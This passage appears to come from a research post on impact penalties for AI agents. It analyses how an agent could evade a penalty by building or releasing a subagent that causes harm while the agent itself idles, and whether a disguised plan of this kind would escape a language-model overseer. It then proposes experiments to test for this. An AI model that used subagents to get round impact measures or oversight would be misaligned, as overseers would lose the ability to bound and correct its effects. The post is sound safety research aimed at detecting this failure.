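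This is encouraging for frequent, minor harms, but there are reasons to doubt it would carry over to subagents. The game experiment starts with λ at zero, whereas Turner recommends starting high and lowering it. In the earlier example, releasing a subagent earns 0.9 and incurs a penalty of 0.5, so the agent prefers to idle only when λ is above 1.8. With the experiment's step size and a 5% target, each fully harmful action raises λ by 0.095. The agent would therefore release 19 harmful subagents before λ was high enough to stop it. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

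Their guarantee also assumes that every action except the baseline has a penalty above zero, and Armstrong's construction is meant to avoid that penalty. It further assumes that the baseline action causes no harm. If a subagent does damage while the agent that made it idles, the damage occurs on a step when that agent chose the baseline, and raising λ can't make it any more idle.

Language-model overseers may still have an advantage over attainable utility, because they can read a plan to start another agent and object to it even if the plan leaves the first agent's abilities unchanged. The experiment doesn't address whether they would notice a carefully disguised plan.

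In the other experiment, from *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents ask one another for favours, some of which harm a team that isn't present. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among the "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The penalty covers only harms that the designers had already identified, so it isn't a general measure of impact. Automatic feedback about the errors a change had caused seemed to let agents keep helping in safer ways.

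This experiment comes closest to the subagent problem because an agent gets something done through another agent. But the helpers already exist, and no agent designs one to evade the penalty.

### A test with a subagent in it

Filan's list has no case in which the system builds a subagent, and none of the experiments above lets the agent do so. Armstrong's corridors do, but he works out what an ideal agent would choose there and doesn't train one. A proper test would have to give the agent at least three options:

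- **Idling**, which earns nothing and serves as the reference point.
- **A modest task** that the agent can do itself, for a moderate reward and a small impact.
- **A subagent** that earns more than either of them when there is no penalty.

The experimenter would then run the agent at many values of λ, including zero, and publish the measured reward and penalty for each option. The experimenter should report the penalty for the subagent separately for building it, switching it on and the period afterwards, because the proposed measures differ mainly in which of these they count.

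| What the agent does as λ falls from a high value to zero | What follows |
|---|---|
| Idles, then does the task, then builds the subagent | A safe range exists, and the two switches show where it lies |
| Idles, then builds the subagent | The subagent earns at least as much reward per unit of penalty as the task |
| Builds the subagent at every λ | The measure gives the subagent no penalty |
| Never builds the subagent, even at λ = 0 | The agent didn't find the subagent worthwhile, so the test says nothing about the penalty |

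An agent may leave the subagent alone because it never discovered the plan, which is why the last row matters. The planning agents that Turner and colleagues used looked nine steps ahead. Even if they had found a pile of parts in one of the levels, they would not have discovered a plan to spend ten turns building a subagent that earned its reward on turn 13.

The level should also continue after the agent gets its reward. Otherwise, as in Turner's off-switch level, the test would mostly measure the penalty for finishing.

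Some comparisons would help explain the result. Testing an inert machine made from the same parts would show whether the penalty responds to the subagent or only to the use of materials. If a subagent that obeys orders and one that ignores them do the same things, they should get different penalties under AUP but similar ones under twenty billion questions. Tests should also vary the number of auxiliary rewards, since Armstrong's gridworlds have only one.

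For a language-model agent, the three options could be to wait, to make a small change to a file, or to start a second program that makes much larger changes after the first agent has stopped. In a closed test environment, the experimenter can run one copy with the second program and another without it, then compare the real outcomes instead of predicted ones. The log has to include the second program's actions, because leaving out their effects is the error the test is meant to detect.

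Testing a very capable agent this way could be dangerous if the penalty failed. One older proposal for testing impact measures is to take an agent that cares only about the next few steps and offer it a huge reward for something drastic, such as blowing up the moon. If the penalty works, the agent should refuse. For a subagent test, those steps would have to be enough to finish building the subagent and see its first results, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to build one.
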